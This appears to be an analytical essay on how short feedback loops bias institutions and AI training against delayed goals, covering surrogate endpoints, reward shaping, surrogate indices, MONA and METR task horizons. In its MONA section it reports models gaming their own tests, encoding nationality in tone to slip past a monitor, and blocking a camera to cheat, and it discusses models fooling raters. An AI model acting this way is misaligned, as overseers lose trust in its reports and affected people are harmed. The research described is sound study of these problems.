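Budish and colleagues found that, across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern remained after they accounted for the number of patients. But early-stage cancers might also attract fewer trials because scientists have fewer ideas for treating them, so they looked for cases where long survival did not mean a long trial.

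For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators accept blood cell counts and related measures as *surrogate endpoints* in place of survival. These cancers had about 112% more trials than others with the same survival rate, and their trials did not become rarer as survival rose. Where survival was short, a surrogate saved little time, and blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that they had more trials overall simply because they are easier to study.

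For each ten-percentage-point rise in the survival rate, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and privately funded ones by about 13%. Waiting has drawbacks for any funder, so public funders also have good reason to prefer quick projects. The larger fall in private trials is the evidence that companies avoid long trials more than is good for society. All six drugs and other products that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

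Impatient managers and patents may both be part of the cause. Patents last 20 years from about the time of invention, so if a company files its patent when the trial begins, a 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves 2. A 1984 American law restores some of the lost time, up to five years. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much each cause contributed. They roughly estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials.

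These results make a good case for surrogate endpoints if the surrogate predicts survival. Cholesterol had decades of supporting evidence from Framingham and elsewhere, but many newer measures have much less. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a review of cancer drugs that American regulators approved between 2008 and 2012. The regulators based 67% of the approvals on surrogates, and after about four and a half years on the market, most of those drugs had either shown no gain in survival or had an unknown effect on it.

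Since 1992, regulators have let some drugs onto the market early on condition that the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. But *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the uses approved this way by 2020 had no completed confirmatory trials. Companies have little to gain from these trials because they are already selling the drug, and a bad result could end the sales.

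New cancer drugs often achieve little, and surrogates are only part of the reason. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covers approvals from 2006 to January 2025 and finds that nearly half of the trials relied on surrogates and only 24.3% showed a substantial benefit. Even in trials where survival was a main measure, the median gain was just 2.1 months.

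### Does competition punish short-term thinking?

Christiano expects organisations that pursue measurable goals to win out over those that don't, even if early measures mislead them badly. Measurable goals are easier to pursue, so the firms, governments and people who pursue them succeed more often and come to control a growing share of resources. On this view, AI can strengthen the effect by widening the difference in difficulty between measurable goals and other goals, even if competition gets no fiercer.

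Ngo replies that this is true only when success depends on people who watch the metrics. Elsewhere, focusing on metrics hurts the organisation. A company that chases fast revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that looks for growth it can sustain. A company that rewards employees for being right about easily checked things will lose to one whose employees think well. Politicians might reward bodies that produce good figures, but Ngo doubts that even this pressure is strong, since governments ignore most of what economists tell them about raising national income.

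Christiano answers that earning money, gaining users and surviving over the long run are easy to measure too. Firms benefit because these goals connect smoothly with shorter ones. Ten years of profit is the sum of forty quarterly figures, for instance, though a manager can sometimes improve one quarter at the expense of the rest. Christiano adds that charities with a clear bottom line also seem better at whatever that number measures. Christiano sees the main advantage as internal, because a measurable goal makes it easier for an organisation to stay coherent and stable.

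Institutions protect some delayed goals, while short-term measures distort others. Competition can protect a company's customers ten years from now, because the company would eventually lose money if they left. It does much less for someone who would have avoided cancer if a company had run an 18-year prevention trial. The company that chose a 3-year trial may have made the most profitable decision over any period, so it may never face a loss that gives it a reason to choose differently. Similarly, a calculus professor who prepares students badly leaves the problem to whoever teaches them next.

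Another of Ngo's objections is that competition is much weaker than Christiano's story requires. The biggest technology companies hold enormous cash reserves, and public institutions barely respond to outside pressure. Ngo also thinks that economies grow mainly through innovation, which is hard to measure. Spare money and slow decisions do protect delayed goals. They allow a university to employ someone who publishes nothing for seven years, but only while rivals and funders tolerate the delay.

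### How cheap AI could weaken the protection

Part of the human advantage at delayed goals therefore comes from weak incentives and slow institutions, and it could shrink even if people's own motives stayed the same. One reason is that AI makes early results cheaper to measure, since an employer could use it to mark every essay and score every phone call. In the multitask formula, less noise (a smaller σ²) justifies a larger bonus as long as p is greater than cq. An employer who overlooks q, the value of the unmeasured work, will set the bonus too high, and the measured results will seem to confirm the choice.

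Better measurement could also help. Carrell and West tracked how each professor's students did in later courses. A university could use AI to do the same, and also reward professors for those results. It would still have to wait for the results, and it would still have no measure of students' curiosity.

An employer who replaces a salaried teacher with an AI may lose work that was never measured or written into the teacher's contract. A fixed wage works because people do some unmeasured work anyway, but a model trained with a method like DeepSeek's learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest a developer can come to a weak incentive is to train only briefly on a doubtful score, as DeepSeek did with its preference-based rewards, and rely on whatever the model learned earlier.

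Clarke argues that institutions might make such changes even if some of their leaders saw the danger, because those that refuse to use AI may fall behind on the results that decide their funding or the next election. The harm may also be hard to recognise, because people could be better off overall for a while. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agrees with much of this but puts more weight on dependency, where society can no longer function without AI systems and so can't easily go back.

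These are predictions, and they depend on which early measures institutions choose. Insler and colleagues' results suggest that a well-designed common exam would do less damage than grades or student ratings. But if the Air Force Academy had compared its calculus professors with an AI tutor only on that term's results, the experienced professors would have been among the first to be replaced, even though their students did better in later courses.

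## How an AI trained on early rewards can still serve distant goals

A university that wants an AI tutor to prepare students for next year's courses has to find something to reward this term. It could estimate next year's results from how each student is doing now, or use early measures that predicted later results in the past. It could ask an experienced teacher which of the tutor's moves will help later. Or it could train the tutor on short tasks and hope that it uses its knowledge of how people learn when it takes on longer ones. Researchers have worked on all four approaches, and each can fail in a different way.

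### Value estimates

A value estimate is a learned prediction of later reward. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, described how to improve such predictions before the final result is known. Conventional methods compared a prediction with the actual outcome. Temporal-difference learning compares it with the next prediction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

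The part in brackets is the same prediction error as in the theory of dopamine, and α (alpha) is the fraction of that error that the learner adds to the old estimate.

Suppose a forester plants oaks, a tree that is sound after a century earns a reward of 100, nothing else earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 1. The value of a tree at any stage is then its percentage chance of lasting the century. Based on old records, the value is 20 for a newly planted tree, 50 for one that has taken root after a year, and 80 for one that is well established after ten years. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a tree that lasts the century produces three updates.

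| Step | Time since planting | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tree takes root | 1 year | 50 − 20 = 30 | Planted: 23 |
| Rooted tree becomes established | 10 years | 80 − 50 = 30 | Rooted: 53 |
| Established tree lasts the century | 100 years | 100 − 80 = 20 | Established: 82 |

A learner that waited for the outcome would raise the first estimate from 20 to 28, but only after a hundred years.

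The forester can also use the prediction errors as early rewards. When a tree takes root, its predicted value rises from 20 to 50, an error of +30. When a tree dies, its value falls from 20 to zero, an error of −20. If 40% of trees take root, the errors average zero. A new planting method that raises that share to 60% has an average error of +10, so the forester can reward the method after one year.

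But suppose the new method relies on frequent watering, which keeps the roots shallow, and only a quarter of the rooted trees last the century. Then only 15% of planted trees survive, fewer than before, yet the average first-year error is still +10. The estimate for rooted trees, which was correct for the old method, is now wrong and will improve only as the trees reach later stages or die.

Value estimates work best when the learner sees many final outcomes. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used temporal-difference learning to train a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, on 1.5 million games against itself, and it played almost as well as the best humans. Because each game ended quickly, the program had many results from which to estimate the value of opening positions. Nobody can collect that many results for a model's parenting advice, because each child takes years to grow up.

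### How a means can become an end

Developers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. Parr (2024), in a university lecture titled *Shaping*, describes two ways this can go wrong. An agent rewarded for keeping a bicycle balanced may ride in circles and never reach its destination. A robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball may stand and vibrate against it instead of trying to score.

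Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of early reward that avoids this:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ (phi), the potential, is any score for how promising a situation is. The agent gains reward when its situation becomes more promising and loses reward when it becomes less so. If having the ball has a potential of 5 and not having it 0, the footballer gains 5 for winning the ball and loses 5 for letting it go, so repeatedly losing and regaining it earns nothing overall.

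The case where γ is 1 shows why this leaves the best policy unchanged. When the extra rewards are added up over an episode, each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start remains. If the potential at the end is always zero, the total depends only on where the agent started, which its actions can't change. A poor choice of Φ can waste a lot of training time, as Parr points out, but it can't make a bad policy the best one. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may do so, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

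This guarantee protects the original reward, so it helps with a distant goal only if the original reward includes that goal. Suppose a developer stops each football match after ten minutes and leaves the potential at 5 for a robot that has the ball when the match stops. The robot then has a reason to keep the ball near the end when it should shoot. Likewise, if an hour-long episode ends with an estimate of how a child will turn out in twenty years, training increases that estimate. The developer can remove this incentive by setting the final potential to zero, but then nothing in the reward refers to the child's future.

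Even a small reward for the wrong thing can do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. When it tries to leave, it has a small chance of succeeding, say 1% per step. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and from there it can move to the goal, which has a large reward, say 100. It then returns to the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

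Now suppose the developer gives the agent a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate state, because that state leads to the goal. Staying there yields 5 per step, while completing the cycle yields only about 1.03, so the agent never leaves. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst result possible. A reward based on changes in potential would avoid this, because an agent gains no potential by staying where it is.

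People can create such rewards without intending to. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and a reward model trained on that choice may score vegetables themselves highly. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices scores each situation by what people expect to follow from it. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) recalls an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human preferences. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent got stuck at the top of the ladder.

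The proof that a slight error leads to the worst outcome covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the goal is valuable but rare and the means is easy to repeat. Many delayed human goals are like this. An AI tutor rewarded for every test a student passes could keep setting tests the student can already pass. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to learn two quantities from people's choices, one for what they want in itself and one for what they expect to come of it.

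### Early measures with a track record

Developers can also get an early score from data on how past cases turned out. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) combines several early measures into one forecast of a later outcome. The method needs an older dataset with both the early measures and the later outcome for the same people, and a newer one from a trial that has only the early measures so far.

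The researchers use the older data to work out h(S), the average later outcome for people with early measures S. They apply h to everyone in the trial and compare the two groups:

estimated effect = average h(S) with the treatment − average h(S) without it

Suppose 70% of people who have a job after one year are also employed nine years later, compared with 30% of those who don't. If a training programme raises employment after one year from 40% to 60%, the predicted employment rate nine years later rises from 46% to 54%. Researchers can therefore estimate the later effect, 8 percentage points, nine years before they could measure it directly.

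The key assumption is that the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measures, so people with the same early measures have the same average prospects whether or not they took part. The link between early measures and later outcomes must also be the same in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme for people receiving welfare, which had assigned participants at random and had nine years of results. Using employment in the first year and a half, researchers could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had used the actual nine-year results. The error is smaller because the forecast leaves out noise from the many events in people's lives that had nothing to do with the programme.

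The same Californian programme also shows how the assumption can fail. Some of its offices concentrated on getting people into jobs quickly, while others provided more education and training. Hotz, Imbens and Klerman (2006), in *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components*, found that quick placement worked better in the short term but training worked better in the longer term. Presumably the training taught people things that their early employment did not reflect. Anyone choosing by early employment alone would have picked the approach that was less effective in the longer term.

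Optimising the index makes such failures more likely. An AI rewarded on the index would try many ways to raise it, whereas the people who ran the Californian programme were not trying to raise a forecast that economists would construct decades later. The AI might find people temporary jobs that end soon after the one-year check. Employment at one year would rise to 60% as before, and the index would again predict a gain of 8 points. But if the extra workers had the same prospects as people without jobs, the real gain would be zero.

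A developer could add wages and contract length to the index, which would catch this trick but not others. Athey and colleagues derive limits on how much error a broken assumption can cause, and suggest testing the assumption against outcomes measured between the early ones and the final one. A developer who trains on the index would have to repeat these tests for each new version of the model, which may raise the early measures in a different way, and would still have to wait nine years for the final check.

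### Judged foresight

When there are no good records, a developer can ask someone who understands the task whether a step is likely to help later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase all the rewards that follow it in the episode. MONA adjusts it to increase only the reward for that step:

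reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

An overseer approves each of the agent's steps according to how much they think it will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but from the overseer's forecasts rather than by trying long plans and repeating those that score well.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps together earn a high score in a way the developer would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

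In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left over. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

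The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead could use one block to hide the hole from the camera, then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data that the Google DeepMind team released for a neural-network version. The agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the agent with MONA never cheated and did what the researchers wanted 99.9% of the time.

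The overseer in that version had perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with two learned models, one that predicted good behaviour and one that predicted cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may be due more to the short training than to the imperfect overseer. Farquhar and colleagues found that an agent could do well even with quite noisy approval if it also planned a few steps ahead, but that the cheating returned when it planned too far ahead.

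MONA is attractive for delayed goals because the approval arrives as soon as the overseer has judged the step, even if the step's effects will take a century. The overseer can take some time over the judgment, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest could involve a prediction market or a whole research project. But the overseer must not base approval on what happens after the agent's action. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the result served as the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy, and the hints about nationality came back.

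This conflicts with the hindsight training that made false promises less rewarding for Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues warn that hindsight also gives a model a reason to interfere with the outcome the evaluator will see, and they think foresight will be safer for very capable systems. But a developer who relies on foresight gives up one of the best ways to correct a mistaken overseer. For example, an overseer in the 1960s who relied on leading medical advice might have approved of putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

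MONA can also make an agent perform worse, because it stops the agent from learning any strategy its overseer can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Because of this loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, since developers could usually notice and correct those systems' cheating. MONA also doesn't stop a model from earning undeserved approval in a single step, so the model can still learn to flatter its overseer.

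AI companies also write down what they want an overseer to look for. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, asks them to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests. It accepts reliance on the model only where the user would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to help users, not flatter them. In constitutional AI, a method Van Roy outlines, a model judges how well behaviour follows such principles, and its judgments provide the reward.

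A written principle can discourage advice that is obviously bad for someone in the long run, such as encouragement to quit a job in anger. It is less useful for choosing between two sensible careers. The judge has to decide within seconds, from the conversation alone, so the reward depends on the judge's prediction of what will be good for the user. If those predictions are systematically wrong, training will pass the error on to the model.

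### Skills learned on short tasks

Developers may not need to put any forecast into the reward. Language models are trained on biographies, medical studies and histories of failed companies, and learn a good deal from them about how decisions turn out. If training on short tasks trains a model to apply what it has learned to whatever people ask, it may do the same when someone asks for help with a twenty-year plan. Companies already rely on this when their chatbots give advice about careers or raising children.

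Ngo and Christiano debated whether an AI trained this way could serve distant goals in the discussion of Ngo's 2021 post. Ngo started from the view that models could learn to reason on tasks with quick feedback and then apply that skill to tasks with slow feedback, without a strong bias toward measurable goals.

Christiano agreed that planning skills could carry over, and suggested several ways a model that plans over 100 days might come to plan over 10,000. It might apply a short-term prediction repeatedly, or deduce which actions are good over the longer period. It might group weeks into years the same way it learned to group hours into days and days into weeks. It might also collect money and influence now and decide later how to use them. Training on gradually longer tasks would remove the ways of thinking that stopped working as the tasks got longer.

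However, a model could do all of this and keep the goal it had learned on short tasks. If that goal was to reduce reported crime, the model could reduce reported crime for decades. Christiano thought it "completely unclear" whether a model that can extend its goals to longer periods can also extend them from things that can be measured to things that can't.

Ngo replied that specific goals don't extend so easily to longer periods, because the long version is usually a very different task. Reducing reported crime over the next hour has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years. Ngo expected models to carry over a more general motivation to follow instructions, because developers can provide enough varied examples to define it fairly well. A model that follows instructions has no particular bias toward measurable goals.

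Christiano argued that the same examples fit another motivation at least as well, which is to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. A model with this motivation might even do better in training, since it would earn a high rating even when following the instruction would not. Christiano also disputed that long tasks are so different from the tasks developers will train on. He argued that making as much money as possible in 100 minutes is nearly useless practice for anything. Useful tasks involve preparing for the future, so he expected developers to look for ways to train models on them, and he thought these tasks would resemble still longer ones.

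Ngo gave a reason to expect the better motivation. During training, a model receives the instructions as input, but not necessarily the reward. Early on, it may not know that a rater exists, and it is too weak to fool one. So it may learn to do what people say before it could learn to please a rater. Ngo accepted that a model able to fool its raters would get more reward by doing so, but hoped its core motivation would have formed by then. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people rated them.

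They also disagreed about whether anyone would notice the difference. Ngo thought whole academic disciplines might spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. If a model had never trained on such studies and still did well in them, few bad motivations could explain it. Studies that take years would also give feedback too slowly for a model to learn how to fool the researchers. Christiano expected the gap to be smaller. Going from one-second tasks to one-month tasks extends the period about a millionfold, while going from a month to two years extends it only 24-fold. A model that aims for high ratings might also produce results that look good on two-year tasks, and developers would then have no way to find out which training methods produced the motivation they wanted.

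Ngo and Christiano were closer in their views by the end than at the start. Ngo had first thought Christiano was predicting narrow goals such as lower reported crime. He found the broader worry about ratings more plausible, but had no strong opinion on how likely it was. Christiano said he often puts the chance of a good result at 25% or 50% at least if people really try when he argues with pessimists, and is happy to argue with optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%.

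Christiano's distinction between distant goals and unmeasured ones seems right. In career advice, for example, the length of the period is no obstacle, since a model can write about the next ten years in a few seconds, but it is unclear whether the model is trying to help the user or to produce an answer the user will like. Ngo's argument about early training has weakened since 2021, because models now learn a great deal about how developers train and rate them before reinforcement learning begins. His broader point still has force, because companies have trained models to follow a huge variety of instructions, and a model that aimed only for high ratings would often have to work out what the person meant to get them.

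### What people have that these methods lack

People have something similar to each of these methods, but with an extra part that makes it more reliable.

| Method | Human counterpart | What the AI version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimates | A trainee learns that revision leads to good exam results | Drives that evolution shaped over many whole lifetimes, such as distress at a baby's cry |
| Surrogates | Doctors treat high cholesterol because of the Framingham study | Researchers who keep checking the measure once people are optimising it |
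| Judged foresight | A grandmother praises a patient parent | An overseer who has watched many cases through to the end |
| Generalisation | Parents change how their baby sleeps when they learn of a danger | A concern for the child that we know was there before the advice |

Developers can supply some of these parts. An overseer could study old records before judging anything, and a company could pay researchers to follow a sample of users for ten years. The concern for the child is harder to supply, because nobody knows how to confirm that a model has it. A parent shows this concern in thousands of situations where no one is evaluating them, including some where doing so requires great sacrifice.

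People also get feedback from several sources at once. A parent who follows a bad rule may hear the baby cry, get a warning from a relative and read a health leaflet that contradicts the rule. Developers could combine methods too, for instance by giving an overseer a surrogate index and asking it to approve only when its own judgment agrees with the index. This helps less if the methods tend to make the same mistakes. An overseer model may have learned from much the same text as the model it judges, and so may share its mistakes about what makes a childhood go well.

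A parent is also usually still there to see the results, and can apply what they learned to a younger child or pass it on to a friend. A model that advises a family on schools this year will probably have been retired long before the child grows up. Its developer could use the result to train a later model, but only if someone had recorded the advice and later asked the family what happened.

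## What growing task horizons show

METR's measurements of task horizons show that AI models can now finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. If a model can do a day's work this year, it may soon do a month's and later a whole career's. But a longer task horizon does not mean a shorter feedback delay, so this growth alone may not bring delayed human goals within reach.

### How METR calculates a task horizon

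To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

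A model then makes six attempts at each task, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers also check for attempts that passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

More capable models have a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% horizon* is the task length at which p = ½. The left-hand side is zero there, so the horizon equals 2 to the power α/β.

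METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 16 hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that its 80% horizon was about 4 hours. On a curve through these two points, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

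| Length of task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Marcus objects that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% shows nothing about reliability, which he considers the main problem with this kind of AI.

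A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. When GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

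### How certain the figures are

The estimates have risen very quickly. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so there were too few failures to show where its limit was. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours with these tasks is unreliable.

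On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. The summary gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months.

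The doubling time is much better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, who would have finished them faster than the others. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

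Nguyen and Fithian question whether every tenfold rise in task horizon reflects the same increase in difficulty. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two look the same on METR's chart. Their method mostly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

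Nguyen and Fithian's warning about longer tasks matters more for delayed goals. They see no reason in advance why the straight line should continue beyond about 30 hours, the longest human time in METR's data. Difficulty could level off again or rise steeply. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical puzzles, describes its results as summaries of one benchmark, not fixed properties of a model.

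### A career in twelve doublings

A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 working hours. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a model would need

log₂(80,000 / 16) = 12.3 doublings

to reach tasks of that length. If horizons grow tenfold a year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months, this takes 3.7 years. With the four-month doubling time it takes 4.1 years. Naam reports a more recent estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's own index of its models' capabilities to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

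| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time at 3.6 months each | Time at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12.3 | 3.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 35 hours | 11.2 | 3.3 years | 3.7 years |

This calculation extends a trend line from tasks of at most 30 hours to a task more than 2,600 times as long, so it should not be read as a forecast. If the trend did continue, a nurse who started work on the day the calculation begins would have about four years' experience when it ends, and 36 years still to go. The task horizon would have grown 5,000-fold, but the feedback delay would still be 40 years, so nobody could yet say how that career had turned out or whether a model's advice at the start of it had been good.

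Faster work by a model shortens a feedback delay only to the extent that people were waiting for the work itself, rather than for a child to grow or a disease to develop. A model that worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, could do 80,000 hours of work in about eleven months. If the work was a proof or a computer program, a developer could score the finished result at once. If it was teaching, the model could write forty years of lesson plans in that time, but the pupils would be only eleven months older.

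A career might not count as a single task in METR's sense. METR regards a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. A family doctor's career is largely a series of short appointments, and a model could handle each of them without a long task horizon. In a long task, as METR uses the term, later steps depend on what earlier ones revealed, as when each repair to a complex program exposes another fault. Some careers are like this, especially in research. Raising a child for twenty years is too, although the parent spends most of that time waiting to see what happens.

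### Proofs and matters of judgment

If early scoring favours measurable objectives, models should do worse than their horizons suggest on work that is slow or difficult to judge. METR's original tasks can't test this prediction, because METR chose tasks that a program can score. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes this and several other differences from real work, most of which METR acknowledges. For example, the tasks involve no other people or AI agents to cooperate or compete with, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when it assesses their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

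The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit the prediction, but models have since improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

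Measurements of overall AI progress can have the same weakness. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR based the estimate on an index of tasks that are easy to verify, and cautioned that it might exaggerate the real improvement.

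Mathematics gives the clearest contrast with judgment tasks. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*. For people, proving the hypothesis is far harder than designing an evaluation, which METR's staff do as part of their jobs. Difficulty for people therefore can't be the only reason that models fail at judgment tasks.

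A long proof also gives early feedback, because the checker can confirm a small lemma long before anyone knows whether the whole argument will work. Even progress in shortening the proof could be measured simply, by counting lines. No program can determine whether the shorter proof helps mathematicians understand prime numbers better.

This contrast is strong evidence that a checkable end helps, but it slightly overstates the difference. A famous proof makes the news, while failed attempts at other problems mostly go unreported. Alpöge also worked on this proof, whereas METR's judgment tasks had no comparable project behind them.

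AI also did poorly in one case where feedback was quick and clear. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time on standard hardware from 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on a recent record, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two gained only about 1% and 1.5%. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

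Two minutes is a very short feedback delay, and the score is a single number. The speedrun was hard because volunteers had already found 82 improvements, including the easy ones. The models in this test were also older than the ones METR rated in November. Still, a clear score isn't enough for success, even if it makes success more likely.

None of this evidence concerns long delays. METR's researchers could judge an evaluation design soon after reading it, just as readers can judge a philosophical argument. The tasks test whether unclear standards hold AI back. Testing the effect of slow results would require work whose success can't be judged for months or years. It is hard to compare models on such work before newer ones replace them.

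### Success rates at OpenAI

Records of real work show a less regular pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

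| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The order of the rows is almost the reverse of what we would expect if only ease of checking mattered. The last row would then be near the top, because a developer can test whether such code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs. Communication would be near the bottom, because people disagree about what makes a good summary.

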